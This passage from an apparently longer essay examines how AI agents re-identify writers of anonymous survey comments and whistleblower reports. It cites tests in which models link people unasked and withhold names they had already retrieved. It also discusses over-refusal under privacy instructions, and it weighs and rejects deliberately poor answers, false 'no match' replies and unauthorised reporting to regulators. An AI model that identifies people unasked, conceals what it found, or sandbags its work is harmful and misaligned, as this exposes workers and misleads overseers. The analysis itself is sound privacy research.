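For example, a user with the same two tables might ask whether customers who write reviews spend more, whether any customer appears in both files, or which anonymous reviewer is customer CUST-2847. Each model received all three requests for 20 pairs of tables per cue type, which makes 180 tests across the three cue types. An agent that matched two rows at random would be right 1% of the time, or 10% if the user had specified the target.

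The researchers then repeated the tests with a privacy instruction. They told the agents not to use shared features to match anonymous records with identified ones, and to offer group statistics if a user asked them to identify someone. The table gives averages across the three cue types. "Linked" means the agent identified the right person at any point in the conversation, and the task score measures whether it completed the work.

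| Request | Model | Linked | Linked, with privacy instruction | Task score | Task score, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82% | 75% |
| | GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48% | 7% | 73% | 63% |
| | GPT-5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 79% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 92% | 7% | 98% | 82% |
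| Find a specified person | o4-mini | 72% | 20% | 77% | 60% |
| | GPT-5 | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| | Claude 4.5 | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |

During ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases with personal or mixed cues, and in 14 when the cues were places and times. GPT-5 did so in at most five. But when the user specified a target, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 cases with personal or mixed cues. A model that rarely identifies people during ordinary analysis may still do so readily when asked.

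GPT-5 did worse at finding a specified person from places and times, mainly because it refused five of the 20 requests. It succeeded in 13. Ko and colleagues suspect that locations and timestamps attached to a target look like surveillance, whereas personal traits look like routine data. Without the privacy instruction, Claude 4.5 refused at most two of 20 requests for any cue type, and no model refused an ordinary analysis.

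These samples are small, so 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently. The tables are also much tidier than a survey, with exactly one match in each pair and no free text.

Claude 4.5 didn't need to identify anyone in most of the ordinary analyses. With the privacy instruction, it linked someone in only 7% of them, and its task score fell by just five percentage points. This partly answers another possible objection, that the tasks required both tables and so made matching rows a natural way to do them.

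### What a privacy instruction can't do

The instruction lowered task scores more when users asked for an identification. Claude 4.5's score fell from 99% to 45% when the user specified a target, which Ko and colleagues attribute to excessive refusal. Some of that drop may be appropriate, since those users had asked for what the instruction forbade. The drop of 5 to 10 points in ordinary analysis is a better estimate of how much task performance an honest HR analyst would lose.

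The instruction also specified that the agents would receive both identified and anonymous data. But an HR assistant may receive a spreadsheet called "feedback" with no indication of which kind it contains. The instruction can prevent accidents and restrain users who go further than the operator allows, but operators write an assistant's standing instructions, and an operator that wants to find its critics will leave this instruction out.

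A model may also follow such an instruction only in its final answer. In Wen and Li's tests, in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it in its searches. Anyone checking an assistant therefore has to look at what it gathers as well as what it writes.

### Matching without expertise

Ko and colleagues also repeated a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix experiment. They gave an agent the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous users and a fragment of one user's ratings, and asked it to find that user. They had altered about half the ratings in the fragment by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. When the fragment contained only two films, GPT-5 found the right user in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the older method.

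This comparison slightly favours GPT-5, because that version of the older method tolerated date errors of only 14 days. With a tolerance of 21 days, the older method reached 60.2%. Claude 4.5 reached 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight films, both models and both versions of the older method succeeded at least 97% of the time. The larger change is in the skill required. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm, whereas the agents received general instructions in plain language, which an HR analyst could write.

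In less tidy data, the agents had to find the outside evidence themselves. AOL released a large set of anonymised search histories in 2006. Ko and colleagues picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate.

They also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations from an internal group of at most 12 people, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a location, an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events across the conversations. No single detail was enough to identify that person. One success isn't enough to estimate how often this would work, but it shows that masking each text separately may not protect someone who has written several.

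### Judging what the outputs add up to

An assistant that checks each answer separately will miss how harmless-looking answers can add up to an identification. It should consider what the recipient could work out from all its answers combined with what the recipient already knows.

Suppose the assistant summarises a survey separately by office, length of service and contract type. Each group has at least ten people, so every summary meets Viva Glint's default threshold for comments. But if all three summaries quote the same remark, its writer belongs to all three groups and may be the only person who does. Anonymity therefore depends on how many people fit everything the assistant has revealed, not how many fit each summary.

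The clearest warning sign is anonymous text supplied together with named writing samples. Routine HR work rarely needs both. An assistant can summarise survey comments without reading anyone's chat messages, and it can advise 12 people on writing more clearly without reading the survey. If it has both, it should find out why before comparing them. A second sign is a request for results about individual comments or employees when the stated purpose requires only totals.

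Renaming a task affects neither sign, so both work well against disguised requests. They work less well against requests split into steps, because a single step may involve only one kind of data. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic suggests that thinking of responses as policies can help when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But many steps would pass this test, and should, because nearly everyone who asks for them has an ordinary reason.

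### Keeping the data apart

A company can avoid relying on the assistant's judgement by never giving any one assistant both kinds of data. The assistant that summarises the survey couldn't access the chat archive or the rota, and the one that searches the chat archive couldn't access survey comments. The two would also need separate memories and logs, since the second assistant could read any survey comment copied into a shared log.

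Ko and colleagues wrote a checklist to keep their test scenarios realistic, and a company could use much of it as access rules. Anyone who uses both sources needs a concrete reason, such as an audit or a formal investigation, and having "admin access" isn't enough. They should receive only the fields needed to answer the question. The checklist also covers why one source is anonymous. A staff survey is usually anonymous because the invitation promised it would be, and that promise is a reason to refuse access to both sources in nearly every case.

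Separating the comments from the chat archive doesn't stop a manager who has read a comment from typing it into the assistant that has the archive. The operator can also change the permissions at any time. The separation would be harder to get around if the survey vendor held the comments and released only summaries.

### Several agents and separate sessions

Separating the data also fails if one person can question every assistant that holds a part of it. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied this with groups of agents that each held a different table. In one scenario, no single agent's data shows which employee took a company-funded trip to Honolulu, but the agents' combined answers on flights, payments, staff details and approvals do.

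Patil and colleagues ran 119 scenarios in which an agent tried to assemble either sensitive or harmless information. They gave this agent a correct plan, so their results approximate the worst case. The table shows the ranges across the three models that played the defenders.

| Defence | Sensitive attempts blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31–71% | 64–69% |
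| Reasoning about what the questioner wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Sharing past questions and voting | 87–90% | 66–70% |

In the third defence, one agent's vote was enough to block an answer. Even so, the agents completed about as many harmless tasks as with ordinary reasoning. Reasoning about the questioner's aims blocked slightly more of the sensitive attempts, but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 2 to 13 percentage points.

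Remembering earlier questions isn't enough by itself. When Patil and colleagues added the history of questions to a simpler defence, the share of sensitive attempts blocked rose from 76% to 92% with GPT-5 but fell from 36% to 30% with the smaller model Qwen3-32B. The more elaborate defences also had a list of sensitive combinations. Someone would have to write such a list for an HR assistant, but it could easily start with the combination of an anonymous comment and its likely writer.

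A person who spreads the task over separate sessions can defeat any defence that depends on remembering earlier steps. A shared record of the sessions would help, but if it shows that a manager asked about Marta in four of them, anyone who reads it learns whom he suspects. The developer may notice patterns that no single conversation reveals, as Anthropic says it can, but only in conversations that pass through its own systems. An operator can use two developers' models, or run an open-weight model itself.

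### False alarms

Plenty of legitimate HR work combines staff records with survey data. An analyst may want to know whether departments with low scores lose more people, or whether flexible hours have helped part-time staff. An assistant that treated every such combination as suspicious would obstruct both analyses.

Even an accurate alarm can flag mostly honest tasks if few tasks are dishonest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 HR tasks aim to identify someone, and an alarm catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 18 dishonest tasks and 49 honest ones, so only 27% of its warnings would be right. If it flagged just 1% of the honest tasks, about 65% of its warnings would be right. A narrow sign, such as named writing samples beside anonymous comments, is therefore a better trigger than a broad one, such as any use of HR data. These error rates also mean that a warning shouldn't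 count as proof of bad intent.

### Responsibility for one step

An office worker who prints a rota isn't to blame if a manager later uses it to work out who complained. But if someone gives her an unsigned comment and writing samples from 12 colleagues, she should ask what the comparison is for. The same standard seems right for an AI assistant. Its responsibility depends on what it could reasonably have noticed and how much its step contributed to the identification.

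Anthropic's constitution says that if an operator gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to the operator. An assistant deceived this way has behaved reasonably if it did its best with the information it had. But if it realises at the last step that the work will identify an anonymous person, having been deceived earlier doesn't excuse completing that step.

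Accidental identification is different, because no one has deceived the assistant. The constitution holds behaviour nobody requested to a higher standard than behaviour somebody did, so an assistant that points, unasked, to the part-timer who joined in March is more clearly at fault than one that an operator tricked into supplying one piece of an identification, even though the analyst meant no harm.

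The constitution also says that Claude needn't act as the last line of defence, since it can rely on Anthropic and operators to have their own safeguards. This is sensible for most tasks, because otherwise Claude would have to treat every request for a rota as a possible attempt to identify a critic. It is less reassuring when the operator is searching for the critic, because Claude then can't rely on the operator's safeguards.

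When several agents each do part of an identification, each may contribute too little to be at fault. The responsibility then belongs mainly to whoever connected them and could see what they would produce together. This may be the operator or the vendor that built the workflow. Otherwise, a company could escape blame by dividing the work among more agents.

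## What an assistant can do besides refuse

If the HR assistant refuses to say who wrote the comment about the rota, any problem with the rota may remain. An operator that asks for a writer's name may have a legitimate need, such as learning what is wrong, testing an allegation or stopping a danger. The operator can usually fix a problem or check an allegation without the name. If it needs the name to stop a danger, the police or the survey vendor can try to identify the writer.

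An assistant can help with all of these needs, and it makes sense to start with whatever reveals least about the writer.

### Questions and summaries

The assistant can ask the HR analyst what she wants the names for and what the survey invitation told staff, without revealing anything about who wrote the responses. The invitation may state who can see the names. Microsoft's sample statement for a confidential Viva Glint survey, for example, says that a limited number of people will have access to identifiable responses, so the assistant can ask whether the analyst is one of them.

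If the analyst replies that the manager wants to know what is wrong with the rota, the assistant can summarise the comments: "Several people say that nobody consulted them about the new rota." It should apply a reporting threshold to each point in the summary, not just to the survey as a whole. If ten people responded but only one mentioned the Porto client, a summary that mentions Porto points to her.

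A summary also protects nobody if the manager can read the originals. Microsoft's Copilot doesn't summarise Glint comments when there are too few, but a manager who gets a summary can open all the comments verbatim from the same report. Perceptyx's *Use Narrative Analysis Agent* describes a similar assistant that requires a minimum number of responses so that nobody can attribute single comments. On request, the assistant also supplies representative comments word for word, and these still show their writers' style.

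Perceptyx's *GenAI Comment Analysis Best Practices* warns that summaries can mislead. A threshold can also hide a serious point that only one person made. If only one comment says that the fire door is locked during the night shift, the assistant shouldn't leave the problem out. It can tell the analyst that somebody should check the fire doors at night, without quoting the comment or saying anything else about its writer.

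### Rewriting comments before managers read them

A manager may want to read individual comments, because a summary loses their detail and tone. An assistant could first rewrite the rota comment as "Staff weren't consulted about the new rota." This removes "whilst", the missing capital letter and the Porto client. It also removes the fact that the rota is a problem for the people who cover Porto, which the manager may need to know to fix the rota.

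Several survey vendors have worked on rewriting respondents' comments. Qualtrics hoped rewriting would let employers ask smaller groups for written answers, according to TechTarget. Eletive's *AI Writing Assistant* describes a tool that reduces identifiable language in a comment when the respondent asks. In September 2026, Microsoft's customer newsletter, *News to Know*, announced that signed-in respondents could have Copilot rewrite their Glint comments. The feature is off unless the employer turns it on.

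In the newsletter's May edition, Microsoft said the comment-rewriting feature could increase "perceived privacy". "Perceived" is the right word, because rewriting a comment doesn't remove the link between a signed-in respondent and her answers. Microsoft also planned a November preview that would let customers export comments to Excel with selected respondent attributes, subject to permissions and confidentiality safeguards. If the export included a respondent's office and length of service, her rewritten comment could be easier to trace than the original would be without those details.

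These tools let the respondent check the new wording before she submits it. If the company's assistant rewrites comments afterwards, she never sees the result, so she can't correct it. The assistant should at least label them as rewritten, so that the manager doesn't treat the wording as hers.

#### What rewriting does to a whistleblower's report

Staufer and colleagues built a tool that a whistleblower can use on her own report. It rates each word by how much that word might help to identify someone. Names and dates start as high risk, and misspelled or unexpected words as medium risk. The whistleblower can change the ratings, since she knows what her colleagues know. Depending on the rating and the type of word, the tool replaces the word with a more general one ("vehicle" for "car"), rephrases the text to avoid it, or deletes it. A language model then rewrites what is left as coherent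 prose in a neutral style.

Staufer and colleagues tested the tool on film reviews by 62 people. An attribution system named the right reviewer for 98.81% of the original reviews, and for 31.22% after the larger of two models had rewritten them, which is still about 19 times the rate expected from guessing. They also report that the tool preserved up to 73.1% of the original meaning, as measured by semantic similarity. But that was with the smaller model and milder settings, so no version achieved both results.

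Rewriting also added false details. When the tool processed 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, 43.3% of the rewritten texts contained new article numbers, 20.5% contained new dates, and 4.7% named people who weren't in the original. Similar errors in the double-invoice report could lead an investigator to look for an invoice that doesn't exist or question someone who wasn't involved.

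A tax investigator told a US congressional committee that "DOJ Tax", a division of the Justice Department, approved charges and then changed its decision. In the rewritten version of his testimony, "the proper noun" approved them, so a reader can't tell whom he was accusing. The rewrite also changed the "gray hairs" the case had given him to "grey body covering".

Staufer and colleagues didn't test their tool with whistleblowers, and they used small models that are now old. A current model would write better and probably invent less, but it would still have to identify which details matter. In their hypothetical example, a manager pours a toxic substance into an oddly shaped sink. The shape of the sink probably doesn't affect whether he broke the law, but the identity of the substance might.

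Small edits keep more of the writer's voice than full rewrites do. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) compares two methods on 53 interview transcripts. One replaced "ChatGPT" with "an AI tool" and left the surrounding words unchanged. The other rewrote whole sentences, so that "I began doing computer simulations" became "computer simulations were conducted". In a staff complaint about the rota, a rewrite like that would hide that the writer works those shifts.

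#### AgentDoxx's protection tests

Wen and Li measured how well several kinds of editing protect people from models that search the web. From their 822 synthetic interviews, they chose 143 whose subjects had already been identified by at least one of 12 model configurations. The identification rate before editing is therefore much higher than for the full set.

| Protection | Characters changed | Subjects identified, average of 12 configurations |
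|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Named entities masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Targeted passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Targeted passages redacted | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Models instructed not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% |

Entity masking replaces names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. Researchers commonly use it when they release text, but at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the subjects after masking. An ordinary phrase with no names to mask can be enough to identify someone if it combines their role with a project and a period of time. In the rota comment, masking would turn "the Porto client" into "the [place] client", but a manager whose team has only one client abroad would still know which client it was.

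To choose better what to redact, Wen and Li had a model study which searches had led to the right person in earlier identification attempts, and which passages had prompted those searches. They then trained a small open-weight model to mark such passages in new interviews. Redacting the marked passages roughly halved the identification rate, to about a third of cases. Paraphrasing them worked less well, presumably because a paraphrase keeps the facts.

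Survey products that look for personal details have the same weakness as entity masking. Gallup's software flags such details in comments so that administrators can redact them. It would catch a phone number but might miss "those of us who cover the Porto client". The administrator also still reads the original. *A False Sense of Privacy*, a study of medical records and chatbot dialogues, found that harmless-looking details can reveal sensitive facts such as a person's age. Desai and colleagues disguised research papers and found that rewriting for style alone doesn't solve this either.

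### Investigating the allegation instead of its author

If a comment or report makes a claim that the company can check, the assistant can offer to check it. For the rota, it can count each person's late shifts and see whether the people who cover Porto have more than their share. For the double-invoice report, it can find out who approved the supplier's invoices and compare them with the delivery records.

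Checking an allegation can expose the reporter too. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) describes an employee who reports a concern confidentially to an independent auditor, who soon afterwards investigates her organisation. Managers see the investigation but not the report, and they may know that only a few people had the relevant information.

Their remedy is to choose partly at random which organisation or department to audit, so that an audit doesn't prove that anyone reported anything. They measure the protection by δ, the most that one report may change the probability of any particular outcome. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the finance director initially thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody reported him. Seeing which departments get audited could then raise his chance of guessing correctly to at most 55%.

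Richter and Kusner propose doing this by adding random noise to a running count of reports about each department and using the noisy counts to decide which one to audit. In simulations, this did much better than the simpler method of picking a department at random with some fixed probability and otherwise auditing the one with the most reports. Their method works best when one department has many more reports than the next. They prove that the simpler method is hardly better than ignoring the reports. With ten departments and a δ of 0.1, it would select the most-reported department at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a purely random choice.

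A rule that hides a single report also limits that report's effect. With a δ of 0.1, the double-invoice report could raise the probability of an audit of the finance department by at most ten percentage points, which would be far too little if the report concerned an immediate danger. The guarantee covers only the choice of whom to audit, so an auditor who asks about one particular call still reveals what the reporter knew.

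When a check is easy to run, the company can run it routinely, so that it can act on a report without drawing attention to the person who made it. For example, an assistant could compare every supplier's invoices with the delivery records each month. If it found a duplicate invoice, the finance director would have no reason to think that anyone had reported it.

### Two-way messaging and independent investigators

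Sometimes the records aren't enough and the company needs to ask the writer a question. Many hotlines allow this without revealing who she is, and some survey products now do too. SHRM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Engagement Surveys* describes a Quantum Workplace tool that lets HR ask about a written comment without learning who wrote it.

The assistant can draft the questions, and it should choose ones that test the allegation without narrowing down who made it. "What are the invoice numbers?" helps an investigator find the evidence. "Were you on the call yourself?" may also be useful, but a yes leaves only nine possible reporters. If the investigator has to ask it, he can first tell the reporter that her answer might help identify her and that she doesn't have to reply.

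Messages can help with some dangers too. If a comment suggests that its writer is suicidal, HR can send her a crisis line number and offer to talk, without learning her name.

Referring the matter to an independent investigator reveals the most, because the investigator reads the whole report and may have good reason to find out who wrote it. It is the right response when the person asking has a stake in the answer. If the finance director asks who accused him, the assistant can decline and suggest that the company's audit committee appoint someone from outside his chain of command. He would then learn whether the allegation was true without learning who made it.

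HR may not be independent enough for this. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) argues that most internal complaints procedures seem designed to limit damage to the organisation, and that a typical complaint goes to an HR department that "exists to protect the company". This is a sweeping claim, and some HR departments do investigate senior people. An outside investigator isn't independent either if the director hires, pays and can dismiss them.

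### A reply that declines openly

Suppose the HR analyst uploads the survey comments and the team's chat messages, and asks the assistant to put a name beside each critical comment. The assistant could reply:

> These comments seem to come from a survey that promised anonymity, so I won't match them to people or narrow them down to a few possible writers. I can summarise what the team said about the rota, leaving out details that only one or two people mentioned. I can also check whether late shifts are shared evenly, or draft an agenda for a team meeting about it. If you're worried that somebody is in danger, I can help you work out whom to contact now, based on what you've seen.

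The assistant tells the analyst plainly which part of the task it won't do, so she won't think a summary means it tried to identify the writer and failed. It doesn't accuse her of anything, because she may only be passing on a manager's request. It also doesn't say it has found a strong match but can't share it, because that would tell her the writer is identifiable and encourage her to try another tool.

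If she answers that the invitation told staff their names would be attached, the assistant can reconsider. It should then suggest using the survey platform's record instead of guessing from writing style.

### Why withholding only the name can fail

The privacy instruction in Wen and Li's tests lowered the average identification rate more than any change to the transcripts did. A similar instruction also greatly reduced matches in the InferLink test. But the effect in Wen and Li's tests varied widely between models. The identification rate for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning effort fell from 95.1% to zero, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified 50.3% of subjects. Llama 4 Maverick identified slightly more subjects with the instruction (47.6%) than without it (42.7%).

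The subjects could still be at risk even when the score was zero. The 12 configurations gave 1,716 answers and withheld a name in 989. In 58% of those 989, the model still described the person's distinguishing details, such as their job, institution and research area. One answer withheld a biochemical engineer's name but mentioned a research fellowship, an unusual type of lectureship and two named institutions, details that anyone could paste into a search engine.

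In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it. One model sent eight queries, two of them containing the subject's real name, received eight pages that named the person, and then returned an empty list. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort both scored zero when given the instruction, but Gemini had retrieved the name for 62% of the subjects and Terra for 18%.

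The invented company's assistant should therefore decline before it compares any messages. If it compared them and withheld the result, its logs might still contain a ranking with Marta at the top.

### Giving a poor answer on purpose

An assistant could also pretend to help. It could deliberately do a poor job of comparing the comments with the chat messages, or report that it found no match when it hadn't looked.

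The best argument for falsely saying that nobody could identify the writer is that it might protect the writer better than an honest refusal. A manager who is refused can try another model, but may give up if they believe the lie. The writer did nothing to deserve exposure, and many people think it is acceptable to lie to someone who is trying to hurt an innocent person.

But the assistant may have misjudged the request. If an authorised investigator is trying to find out who threatened a colleague, he'll know to look elsewhere after an open refusal, but a false "no match" may make him stop looking. He also can't correct the assistant's mistake if he doesn't know about it. A deliberately bad ranking is worse, because it may put an innocent colleague at the top.

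The deception would also stop working once people knew about it. Employers would distrust every "no match", including the true ones, and might wonder whether the assistant had also tampered with other work, such as the payroll. People testing the assistant couldn't tell whether it was unable to do something or only unwilling. Under Claude's constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task, and needn't always explain why, but it shouldn't deliberately give a weaker result while pretending to do its best.

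### Warning employees

If Marta uses the same HR assistant to ask about her holiday allowance, it could also tell her that somebody has tried to find out who wrote the survey comments.

A survey respondent has a strong interest in knowing that someone is trying to identify her, because a warning would let her complain and be more careful in the next survey.

But the assistant knows only part of the situation. The search may be part of a lawful investigation, and a warning could reach the person who sent the threats. To warn only the writer, the assistant would have to work out who she is, which it declined to do. It could warn all 12 members of the team, but that might alarm them over a request the analyst had already dropped. It would also be sharing one user's conversation with others, which employees wouldn't want it to do with their own questions.

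An assistant has a much stronger reason not to mislead employees than to volunteer a warning. If Marta asks whether her survey answers are anonymous and the assistant has reason to doubt that they are, it shouldn't reassure her. It can say it can't vouch for their anonymity and point her to the survey's privacy statement and the vendor. The operator can also authorise a general warning in advance. Microsoft's sample statement already tells respondents to take care not to identify themselves in comments, and an assistant could explain that role, project and writing style can all identify someone.

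### Reporting the operator to outsiders

The most drastic response would be to tell a regulator or a journalist that the company is trying to unmask a whistleblower. If the search is secret, the assistant may be the only witness. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI systems should sometimes be able to report wrongdoing. They say whistleblowing serves the public by breaking a duty of secrecy, and matters more where laws are weak and companies know far more than the people they affect.

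Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an AI system be allowed to report the organisation that makes or deploys it only under certain conditions. The system must have had privileged access to the information, and it must allege a serious wrong. Its account must be coherent, and reliable evidence mustn't contradict it. It must also use an authorised channel, starting with internal compliance and moving to an independent auditor or a regulator if that fails. In urgent cases, it can go straight to the auditor or regulator. Disclosing privileged information without meeting these conditions counts as unauthorised. The researchers treat reports about a system's user separately, as possible exceptions to the user's right to confidentiality.

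False reports are one danger they want such rules to prevent. Suppose a widely used HR assistant handles a million requests a month and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of them. Regulators would receive 100 false accusations every month, each against a company that may have had a good explanation. Someone could also trigger a false report on purpose, for instance by using the finance director's account to ask who had accused him. And a report that quotes the hotline message would spread details that could identify whoever wrote the message.

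The law on such reports is unsettled too. Slavkovik and colleagues note that the EU directive protects people who report wrongdoing, but that it is unclear whether it protects someone who sets up a system to report it. It is also unclear who would be liable for a wrongful report. And in many countries a regulator could do nothing about an attempt to identify someone who gave critical answers in a survey, because no law clearly forbids it.

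Anthropic's constitution says it could be right in principle for Claude to report severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for such reports.

A company can remove much of the conflict by authorising its assistant to raise concerns internally. For example, it could instruct the assistant to alert the head of compliance whenever anyone asks it to identify a hotline reporter, and tell all users about these alerts. The alert would include who asked and when, but not the report's text or the names of possible reporters. At Barclays, such an alert might have reached compliance as soon as Jes Staley asked who had written the letter. It would do little at a company where the head of compliance also wants to identify the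 reporter.
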